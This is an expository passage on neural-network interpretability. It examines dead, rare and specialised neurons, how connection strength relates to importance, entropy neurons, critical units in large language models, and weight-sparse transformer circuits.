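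Researchers face the same problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that counting silent features in a single training batch often marks rare but meaningful features as dead. Its main measure uses windows of 10,000 training steps, or 10 million to 50 million tokens. The paper also records how many features silent in one window fire in the next. When rare SAE features are counted before and after pruning, a small sample can likewise make some of them look dead.

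A neuron that stays silent on one set of texts may fire on another, so testing it on more text can never prove that it is dead. For some ReLU neurons, it is possible to prove this from the weights. In most OPT models, a normalisation step limits the length of a neuron's input vector x. If that length is at most R, the weighted sum w·x + b can't exceed R‖w‖ + b, where w is the vector of incoming weights, ‖w‖ is its norm and b is the bias. If this maximum is below zero, the neuron cannot fire on any text. The calculation allows for input vectors that no real text would produce, so a neuron that doesn't meet this condition may still be dead in practice.

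### Neurons that detect particular tokens

Some neurons that do fire respond to very little. Voita and colleagues identified token detectors in three steps, using more than 5 million tokens of text:

1. They selected neurons for which between one and five tokens accounted for at least 95% of all firings.
2. Among those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95% of the time they appeared.
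3. They counted the neuron as a detector if the remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95% of its firings.

The second step matters because a neuron might fire only at "school" but miss most occurrences of the word. In the 66-billion-parameter model, 5,351 detectors passed all three steps. They are a small minority of the model's neurons, since each layer has more than 35,000.

Most detectors respond to variants of one word. One fires at "weather" with or without a capital letter or a preceding space, and another at "school", "schools" and "schooling". A third fires at "he", "him" and "himself", and "he" and "him" are among the most common words in English. A specialised neuron can therefore fire often, because its firing rate follows the frequency of its tokens.

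The detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. In the largest model, no single layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000. So there is little evidence that each detector is duplicated in another layer.

When the "weather" detector fires, its outgoing weights promote likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" but, unexpectedly, suppress "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors push the residual stream away from the tokens that activate them. According to Voita and colleagues, this happens because the residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so the model removes information that is no longer needed.

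Suppression is also common in the groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a language model to classify the groups by behaviour. It labelled 42.3% of them as completing common phrases, such as "make up", and 19.5% as suppressing tokens. They classified only groups that passed their causal tests on at least ten new prompts, so the method could easily miss behaviours that matter on very rare inputs.

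### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

Another way to study rarity is to start with rare tokens and look for the neurons that most affect their prediction. Liu and colleagues did this in *Emergent Specialization* by replacing the activation of one last-layer neuron at a time with its mean. They counted a token as rare if it was a correctly spelled English word below the 50th percentile of frequency.

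They then ranked the neurons by the average size of the change in loss. Over part of the ranking, the effect followed a power law:

log(effect) ≈ −κ × log(rank) + β

Here κ and β are constants fitted to the data. Under this rule, doubling a neuron's rank divides its effect by the same number each time. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7% of neurons had larger effects than the rule predicts, and about 11% followed it. The effects of the remaining 87.4% fell much faster with rank and were negligible. The top neurons' excess over the rule's prediction was close to zero early in training and grew as training continued.

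*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar group in several GPT-2 and Pythia models, containing about 1% of last-layer neurons. Repeating the ranking for common tokens produced no such group. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) includes only the top 15 to 20 neurons in the group, less than 0.5% of the layer in both models tested. The size of the group evidently depends on where researchers draw its boundary.

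These neurons are strongly connected, because mean ablation shifts the residual stream in proportion to a neuron's outgoing weights. Only a final normalisation and the conversion into token scores follow the last layer, so no later neuron can amplify a tiny contribution. Weakly connected neurons would be expected among those with negligible effects, which hardly affected rare tokens on average. That group could still include a neuron that matters for a single rare word, because a sample of 25,088 tokens might not contain that word.

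The results also do not show that the influential neurons fire rarely. Liu and colleagues selected them for their effect on rare tokens as a group, not for responding to particular words. A neuron that moves probability from common tokens to rare ones in general would qualify even if it fired constantly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons of roughly this kind, which adjust each token's score according to how common the token is.

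The neurons may respond to uncertainty rather than rarity, since rare tokens often appear where the next word is hard to predict. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven "consensus" neurons that usually fire, several of them on more than 80% of tokens. When all seven fire, the token is usually punctuation or a function word such as "the". When none fires, it is often a paragraph break or a rare fragment of a word. Before the layer acts, the probability of the model's preferred next token averages 0.249 when all seven fire and 0.057 when none does. The relationship between firing and confidence remains after controlling for token frequency.

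### Whether the influential neurons form a module

Liu, Wang and Li also asked whether the influential neurons form a separate module for rare tokens. They built a graph by linking neurons whose activations carried information about each other, then measured its modularity, which is high when a graph divides into tightly linked groups. A neuron's position in the layer doesn't affect the measure, since the order of neurons is arbitrary.

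Modularity was between 0.27 and 0.39 for the influential neurons and between 0.15 and 0.19 for random ones. The difference was statistically significant in only one of five models, and the researchers conclude that the influential neurons are scattered. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the influential neurons had higher modularity in every model. Liu's separate study, which used correlations between activations, supports the conclusion more clearly, with modularity of 0.03 to 0.11 for influential neurons and 0.04 to 0.09 for random ones.

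Influential neurons are somewhat more coordinated than random ones. Liu, Wang and Li counted how many independent patterns were needed to explain 95% of the variation in a group's activations. The number was 72% to 81% of the group's size for influential neurons and 82% to 90% for random neurons.

These neurons depend on many attention heads, and none seems to be dedicated to rare tokens. In GPT-2 XL, Liu found that removing the most important single head reduced the neurons' activation by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head and 45.3% for all the heads in a layer. Liu describes the findings as correlational and notes that ablation can miss functions that several components share.

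These findings don't cover the rarest tokens. *Distributed Specialization* excluded tokens below a sharp bend in the frequency curve because they behaved inconsistently across analyses, then defined rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of the remaining tokens. The excluded tokens are the ones most likely to depend on neurons that almost never fire.

### Different circuits for the same computation

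If rare tokens needed their own mechanism, a model should use different internal connections to perform the same task on rare and common tokens. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by extracting circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to perform a task. In their copying task, a prompt contained a sequence of random words and later repeated its start, and the model had to produce the word that came next the first time.

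The researchers ran five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. To extract each circuit, they went through the model's connections one by one, replaced each signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, and discarded the connection if the output barely changed. They did this three times for each model and set of words, which gave 75 circuits.

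The circuits initially appeared specialised. In the largest model, those for the lowest band contained 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for the highest band. Circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

But connections found for only one band helped the other bands almost as much. The researchers started with the connections common to all five sets of words and added those specific to one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the words used to find the added connections and by 73.3 points on the others. The specific connections were also unstable, as 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of three extractions. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on another. In all but the smallest model, the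 output followed the substituted state at least 94% of the time, and whether the words came from the same band made almost no difference.

The method can find separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow either of two rules: copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

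This result does not rule out specialised neurons. The method treats each feed-forward block as a single component, so it cannot detect different neurons at work within the same block. Copying a word requires no knowledge of what it means or when it is likely to appear, whereas Liu and colleagues measured predictions of rare tokens in ordinary text. The main analysis also left out the rarest band because it contained too few suitable words.

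One remaining difference between rare and common words was the depth at which the model's preferred output settled. When the researchers read off that output after each layer, it settled at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for low-frequency words and at 61% to 72% for high-frequency words. They could not explain the delay, but late feed-forward blocks contributed slightly more to low-frequency words.

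### Single neurons in current models

Newer models have gated neurons, which can respond to two patterns at once. As described earlier, a SwiGLU neuron's activation is SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where g holds the gate weights and u the "up" weights. When g·x is large and positive, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged, so the activation is approximately

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((u + g)·x)² − ((u − g)·x)²]

A neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input points along u + g and strongly negative when it points along g − u. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as two features, one for each sign. A single firing rate can hide the difference between them, since a neuron could activate positively often and negatively very rarely.

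Small sets of gated neurons can account for some behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. When they kept about 200 neurons active and held the others at their mean activations, the model's preference for the correct verb was almost fully preserved. They chose neurons by their estimated effect on these sentences, so the set could include neurons that are silent on most other text.

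They also examined how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with large estimated effects, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Even these neurons were not perfectly specific: one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one that helps produce "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'".

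How specialised a neuron looks depends on which of its activations researchers examine. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are wider networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output using only a few active features at a time. They used an automated test to measure how easily the examples that activate a neuron or feature could be told apart from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron that looks specialised when researchers examine only its top examples may therefore also respond, more weakly, to several other things.

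Transcoder features and neurons differed most clearly on rare phrases. The researchers took 1,500 two-token phrases from web text and chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each neuron or feature contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it divides its feed-forward layers into many experts, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

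The neurons had nevertheless scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well they separated text with the phrase from text without it. A high score on this measure can be misleading for rare features. If a phrase makes up 1 in 100,000 tokens and a neuron fires on every occurrence but also on 1% of other tokens, it fires wrongly about 1,000 times for each time it fires correctly.

Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that detect two-token and three-token phrases, which seems to conflict with Shabalin and Piotrowski's result. But Voita and colleagues started with neurons and looked at what activated them, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski started with phrases and looked for matching neurons. Both results could hold, because a model could have thousands of phrase detectors and still have none for most phrases. The models also differ in their activation functions.

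A specific concept can correspond to a combination of neurons rather than a single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active, but each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded more specifically to "red".

Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the phrase and colour features that its transcoders contain. Across 13 openly available transcoders, about half of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons, and these fired on average more than ten times as often as the rest. The rarer, unmatched features were much less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and nearly half of those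 matched single neurons.

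## Whether connection strength shows what a neuron matters for

Developers often prune the neurons with the smallest weights, which is safe only if small weights mean low importance. Another assumption is that neurons that respond to a narrow range of inputs are weakly connected or do little for the network. Either assumption could be true without the other.

### Small weights and low importance

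Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, compared neurons' weights with their importance in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They measured importance with the Shapley value, from game theory. If neurons are added to an empty network one at a time, a neuron's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

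Shapley values deal with duplicate neurons better than removing one neuron at a time. Suppose two neurons do the same job, and accuracy is 90% with either or both of them and 10% with neither. Removing one doesn't change accuracy. But when the neurons are added one by one, the first adds 80 points and the second adds none, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 40 points.

The researchers then compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. In networks trained without any penalty on the weights, the two were almost uncorrelated up to a width of about 50 neurons, which was just enough for the task, but the correlation rose in wider networks. With an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the absolute size of each weight, the correlation was high at every width. An L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each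 weight, also gave a higher correlation than no penalty.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that every neuron contributes in a network that is just large enough, so importance depends on more than the size of the weights. A wider network has more neurons than it needs, and a subset can dominate and acquire larger weights. Penalties strengthen this tendency by shrinking weights that contribute little. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 160 with the lowest Shapley values did not affect accuracy if training had included a penalty. Removing the other 40 lowered the accuracy of these networks to chance, while a network trained without a penalty still got 50% right.

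Rescaling may explain part of the difference. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias have norm A and its outgoing weights have norm B. Rescaling them by a factor s, as described earlier, changes the sum of squares that an L2 penalty acts on to

s²A² + B²/s²

This sum is smallest when sA = B/s, so the penalty pushes the two norms towards equality. The sum is then 2AB, which rescaling cannot change. Training with an L2 penalty therefore makes the size of a neuron's weights a more reliable measure of how strongly it is connected. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation also rose in wide networks trained without one.

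*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) describes weakly connected neurons that barely affected a network's accuracy. The network had 256 hidden ReLU neurons and learned to add two numbers modulo 97, where the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 97. In most neurons, the incoming weights alternated between high and low values at regular intervals along the range of input numbers. The other neurons had no clear pattern and tended to have smaller outgoing weights. Silencing all the neurons without a clear pattern changed accuracy by an average of 0.04 percentage points over 15 training runs.

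Two features of the experiment made this outcome likely. Swaroop used very strong weight decay, and similar penalties made weight size informative in the digit networks. Every pair of numbers was also equally common, so the weak neurons had no rare inputs to specialise in. The result shows that weakly connected neurons can be leftovers from training, but it cannot show what they do in a language model.

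*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports the effect of silencing, one at a time, the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer of a digit classifier. The damage was greatest for neurons whose incoming weights, taken together, had moved furthest from their random starting distribution. Four of the 20 neurons barely mattered. Without weight decay, a neuron can keep sizeable random weights that training never put to use, so the change in a neuron's weights may indicate its importance better than their size does. But a single layer of 20 neurons is a small sample.

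### Selective neurons and average accuracy

Much of the evidence on selective neurons comes from older image classifiers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* compared each unit's class selectivity with the damage from silencing it. In a convolutional network, a unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In an ImageNet classifier, silencing selective units did no more damage than silencing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that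 highly selective units might even harm a network. They measured selectivity for whole classes, and noted that the results might not hold for features such as textures or object parts.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units had little effect on overall accuracy, but found large effects on individual classes. Both can be true because a large loss in one class out of 365 barely changes the average, as in the earlier example of the bed unit.

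Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points, but that drop alone lowers overall accuracy across the 365 classes by only about 0.14 points. Removing the bed unit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, equivalent to a net loss of about 73 points added up over all the classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms accounted for 38 of those points. Overall accuracy can also understate the damage because small gains in some classes offset losses in others.

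For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Each class had only 200 test images, so picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes will always pick up some chance fluctuations. Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of units, which did less damage to the worst-hit classes than removing single units. The concentration of damage in particular classes is therefore at least partly a real property of the units.

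A class usually depends on several units. Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

Specialised neurons are easier to notice when there are few classes. In the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied, silencing a neuron that mattered mainly for the digit 1 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, roughly what a classifier loses by failing on one digit out of ten. Silencing another neuron, which mattered for many digits, lowered accuracy by 44.5 points.

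Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units in the first place. Removing a unit from a finished network can't answer this, because the rest of the network has learned to work with that unit. They therefore changed the training loss to

classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In one network trained on ten classes of small photographs, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In another network, trained on a harder set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

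Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units, in case a network had kept its selectivity by spreading it over them, and found that selectivity had fallen there too. Their results show that image classifiers can work well without class-selective units. But an ordinary trained network may have come to depend on its selective units, so the results don't show that a developer can safely delete them.

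Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the data. A selective neuron could therefore help a network learn early in training but contribute little by the end.

### Selectivity and weight size in the same units

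Two of these studies also measured weights, which allows a direct test of whether selective units are weakly connected. Morcos and colleagues compared each filter's selectivity with the L1 norm of its weights, the sum of their absolute values. They found no correlation in the ImageNet classifier. In the ten-class photograph classifier, more selective filters tended to have smaller weights, which seems to support the supposition.

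However, these weights are a poor measure of connection. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output to a standard size before the activation function. If every weight in a filter doubles, normalisation cancels the change almost exactly. Training can strengthen or weaken the filter through the normalisation layer's own scaling factor or the outgoing weights, but the filter's L1 norm includes neither.

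Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in AlexNet without batch normalisation, where the size of the incoming weights affects the output. Removing units with larger weights tended to do more damage, both to overall accuracy and to accuracy on the worst-hit class. Removing more selective units also did more damage to the worst-hit class, but less to overall accuracy. In this network, then, units critical for one class were more likely to have large weights than small ones. The comparison still did not include outgoing weights.

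Neither study tests rare features. A unit that responds only to waterfalls is selective, but waterfall images were as common in the test as any other class. In ordinary text, a neuron may respond to something that appears once in a million tokens.

### Large weights that the output layer barely reads

Large weights can also be misleading about what a neuron does. A language model's output layer, the unembedding, multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix to score each token. The null space of this matrix is the set of directions that don't affect any score, so a neuron can have large outgoing weights in those directions without directly changing any token's score.

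Suppose the residual stream contains only two numbers, x and y, and there are two possible tokens, A and B. The unembedding gives A a score of 3x and B a score of 0, so y has no direct effect. Before the unembedding, the model normalises the vector (x, y) by dividing it by its length. Real models use a slightly more complicated normalisation. Now add a neuron that contributes (0, 12):

| | Vector | After normalisation | Score of A | Probability of A |
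|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 95% |
| With the neuron | (5, 12) | (0.38, 0.92) | 1.15 | 76% |

The neuron's whole contribution lies in the null space, but it lengthens the vector from 5 to 13. Normalisation therefore divides by 13 instead of 5, which shrinks x and lowers the probability of A, though A is still the preferred token. If the divisor stayed at 5, the neuron would have no effect.

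*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that work this way. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen directions of the 768-dimensional residual stream to almost zero. Six neurons in the last layer have large outgoing weights that point almost entirely in those directions. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens.

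Stolfo and colleagues checked the mechanism by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean, first with the normalisation's divisor free to change and then with it held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for the entropy neurons and removed most of that change for some of them. The researchers also found entropy neurons in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and LLaMA families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

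One of the six, neuron 2378, becomes more active when a passage repeats earlier text, which GPT-2 Small usually predicts with high confidence. When the researchers stopped the neuron from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally makes predictions less confident, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. A test that checked only whether the preferred token had changed would miss most of this effect.

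An entropy neuron's large weights correctly indicate that it is important, since weight decay would probably have shrunk them if they had done nothing useful. Inferring the neuron's function from the tokens that its outgoing weights promote would be a mistake, because its direct effect on every token is small.

### Half of the output, but little effect

Even a neuron's contribution to its layer's output, which depends on both its activation and its outgoing weights, can be a poor guide to its importance. *Darkness Visible* divides up the output of GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer, which has 3,072 neurons, and focuses on the 11.3% of tokens for which neuron 2123 is strongly active. These tokens are often word fragments, where the model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain.

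On these tokens, the study sorts 20 neurons into three groups, mainly by how often they fire. It then sets each group to zero and measures perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

| Group | Neurons | Share of output norm on the selected tokens | Change in overall perplexity when removed |
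|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |

The core neurons supply more than half of the output norm, but removing them raises perplexity only from 31.79 to 31.86. The differentiators supply less than half as much of the norm, but removing them raises perplexity by about six times as much. Removing the specialists slightly improves the model's predictions, although one of them clearly detects paragraph boundaries.

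The output norm and the perplexity in this comparison were measured on different sets of tokens. If the whole effect of removing the core neurons fell on the 11.3% of tokens used to measure their output, perplexity on those tokens would rise by about 2%, which is still a small effect for half of the layer's output. The average change in perplexity also combines a 2.4% rise on tokens where few of the seven "consensus" neurons described earlier were active with a 0.4% fall on tokens where most of them were.

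*Darkness Visible* attributes the small effect to the core neurons pushing the output towards common words such as "the" and "and", which the residual stream already favours. The null space may also contribute. Three of the five core neurons (1611, 2123 and 2910) are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified in the same layer, so much of their output goes in directions that the unembedding barely reads. A list of the tokens that such a neuron promotes most does not show how weakly it promotes them.

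Two more entropy neurons, 584 and 2378, belong to the differentiators, the group with the largest effect. A neuron that writes into the null space can therefore still be important. Its effect depends on how much it changes the length of the residual stream and whether the resulting change in confidence improves the predictions.

### A retest of "knowledge neurons"

*Darkness Visible* also questions an earlier claim that particular neurons store particular facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients to identify "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older language model. The method scales a neuron's activation up from zero to its actual value and adds up the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way. A neuron gets a high score if changing its activation strongly affects that probability.

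The retest applied this method to GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer, using 20 prompts about facts such as capital cities. For each prompt, it took the 20 highest-scoring neurons. If these neurons stored individual facts, different prompts should have produced mostly different sets. But eight neurons each appeared in at least 16 of the 20 sets. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons in a set were among the 27 that the study had already linked to general functions, such as detecting predictable text, compared with 0.18 expected from random selection.

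Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. These neurons mostly push the output towards common function words, so removing them makes a factual answer more likely. Copying their activations from one prompt to another did not transfer a fact in any of five attempts.

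The retest shows that a neuron can strongly influence a factual answer without storing the fact. The high number of general-purpose neurons is less surprising than the comparison with random selection suggests, because integrated gradients selects influential neurons, and general-purpose neurons influence most predictions. The study also covers only the last layer of one small model. Earlier layers may already have retrieved the fact, and BERT may work differently from GPT-2.

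### A few units that a model cannot do without

At the other extreme, removing a handful of units can destroy a large model's ability to produce language. Qin, Yu and colleagues searched for such units in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025). In Qwen2.5-72B, setting three units to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. The model then scored zero on all seven benchmarks in the study, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions.

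The number of units needed varied widely. Three were enough in several models, but Qwen2.5-32B needed 45, and even then its perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101. Larger models did not consistently need more units than smaller ones.

Removing units one at a time would have missed most of this damage. For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units:

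| Units removed | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Each unit looks almost unnecessary while the others are present. This is an extreme version of the problem with duplicate neurons. A pruning method may not be able to remove several units together safely, even if each one scores low when removed alone.

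The critical units belong mainly to the "down projection", the matrix that holds the hidden neurons' outgoing weights, so most of them are probably not hidden neurons in the sense used so far. Each output of this matrix is a single number that the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. It combines contributions from every neuron in the layer, so removing it is different from removing a neuron.

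Qin and colleagues also silenced units in the gate and "up" projections, which does switch off individual hidden neurons. The effects were much smaller, but removing the ten highest-ranked units still raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

These results provide little evidence about whether the critical units have large weights, because the researchers ranked units by how much adding noise to the input changed their activations. Ranking by activation size did not find the same small sets. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, removing up to 1,000 units chosen by activation size did far less damage. Setting a unit to zero may also cause damage because later layers rely on it having a roughly constant value, even if it carries no information about the input. Replacing the unit's value with its mean would help to distinguish this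 effect from a loss of information.

The critical units are also the opposite of specialised neurons. Losing them ruined every task the researchers tried, so an ordinary average would show the damage.

### Weak connection and rare features in the same neurons

None of these studies selects weakly connected neurons and then tests whether they respond to rare features. There is therefore no direct evidence that they do, and the closest evidence suggests the opposite.

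That evidence comes from the shared neurons described earlier, which Gurnee and colleagues found had low firing rates and large weights. The same pattern held in two smaller models, Pythia-160M (1.3% of neurons shared) and GPT-2 Small (4.2%).

The shared neurons also had strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input closely matches its incoming weights. Their weighted sums were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that detects a single uncommon feature. The sums of other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. These models use GELU, which does not allow exact rescaling, so their weight norms are easier to interpret than those of a ReLU network.

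But the researchers selected the neurons because they were shared between models, which could have excluded weakly connected ones. A neuron with small weights receives small gradients, so it may be less likely to represent the same feature in every training run. Some of the more than 95% of neurons that were not shared could be weakly connected and specialised for a rare feature. Gurnee and colleagues also inferred the shared neurons' importance from their large weights under weight decay, without removing them to see what changed.

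Liu and colleagues compared the shapes of the weight distributions for neurons that influence rare tokens and for random neurons, but a distribution's shape does not show whether the weights are small overall.

A direct test would need to measure connection separately from firing rate. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, a neuron's share of its layer's output on a particular token:

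share = (u·m) / (m·m)

Here u is the vector the neuron adds, and m is the whole layer's output. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If m is (4, 3) and the neuron adds (2, 1.5), its share is one half. If it adds (−3, 4), its share is zero, because that vector is perpendicular to m. Exchanging scale between a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves u unchanged, so the share stays the same.

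The paper distinguishes a strong but rarely used pathway, like that of example neuron B, from a weak and rarely used one, like that of neuron C. For very rare features, researchers would need to calculate a neuron's share of the layer's output only on tokens where it fires, since averaging over all tokens would make B look weak. They could then compare weakly and strongly connected neurons that fire at similar rates, removing each one to measure the change in loss on those tokens. Removal is essential because the core neurons in GPT-2 Small supply a large share of the layer's output but have little effect on the model's predictions.

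## Networks trained or pruned to have few connections

A neuron with few connections is not necessarily weakly connected. Suppose three neurons each read a residual stream of 2,048 numbers:

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Norm of incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 weights of 1, the rest zero | 1.73 |
| E | 2,048 weights of 0.038 | 1.72 |
| F | 2,048 weights of 0.001 | 0.05 |

D has only three connections, but they are strong. E has almost the same norm as D, because its many small weights add up. Only F has weak incoming weights overall. Removing every individual weight below 0.05 would eliminate all of E's connections but none of D's. Rescaling can't change the number of connections, since a zero weight stays at zero.

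### Holding most weights at zero

OpenAI researchers have trained language models in which every neuron has to resemble D. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights different from zero. Each training step had two parts:

1. An ordinary AdamW update changed the weights, including those at zero.
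2. The program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

The share of weights kept fell gradually from 100% to its target over the first half of training. A weight at zero could become nonzero again if an update made it large enough to be kept.

The limit on connections was meant to make a model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, since each extra neuron uses up connections. The researchers also tried to keep at least four nonzero weights on every neuron to reduce the number of dead neurons, but many died anyway. They suspect that this minimum kept some useless neurons alive, which could make a random sample of neurons look less specialised.

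### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They divided the model into nodes, which include single neurons, single attention channels and the points where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. For each task, they did the following:

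1. They gave every node an adjustable number that switched it on or off. Switching a node off froze it at its mean activation over the training text.
2. They trained these numbers, but not the model's weights, to keep both the loss on the task and the number of active nodes low.
3. They adjusted the number of active nodes until the loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

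An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the researchers used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They measured a circuit's size by the number of its edges, the nonzero weights connecting its nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

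One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block produce two signals in the residual stream. One signal is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model outputs.

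The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of those connections play no part in this task. These neurons have few connections, but they don't detect anything rare, since quotation marks are very common in Python.

### The cost in capability

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little speed from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions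 of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem in November 2026.

### Circuits that misrepresent the model

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the mechanism that the full model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third task, only two of them did.

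Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". The model is unlikely to have learned the nonsensical rule in training, so pruning had probably assembled a new mechanism from parts that normally did other things.

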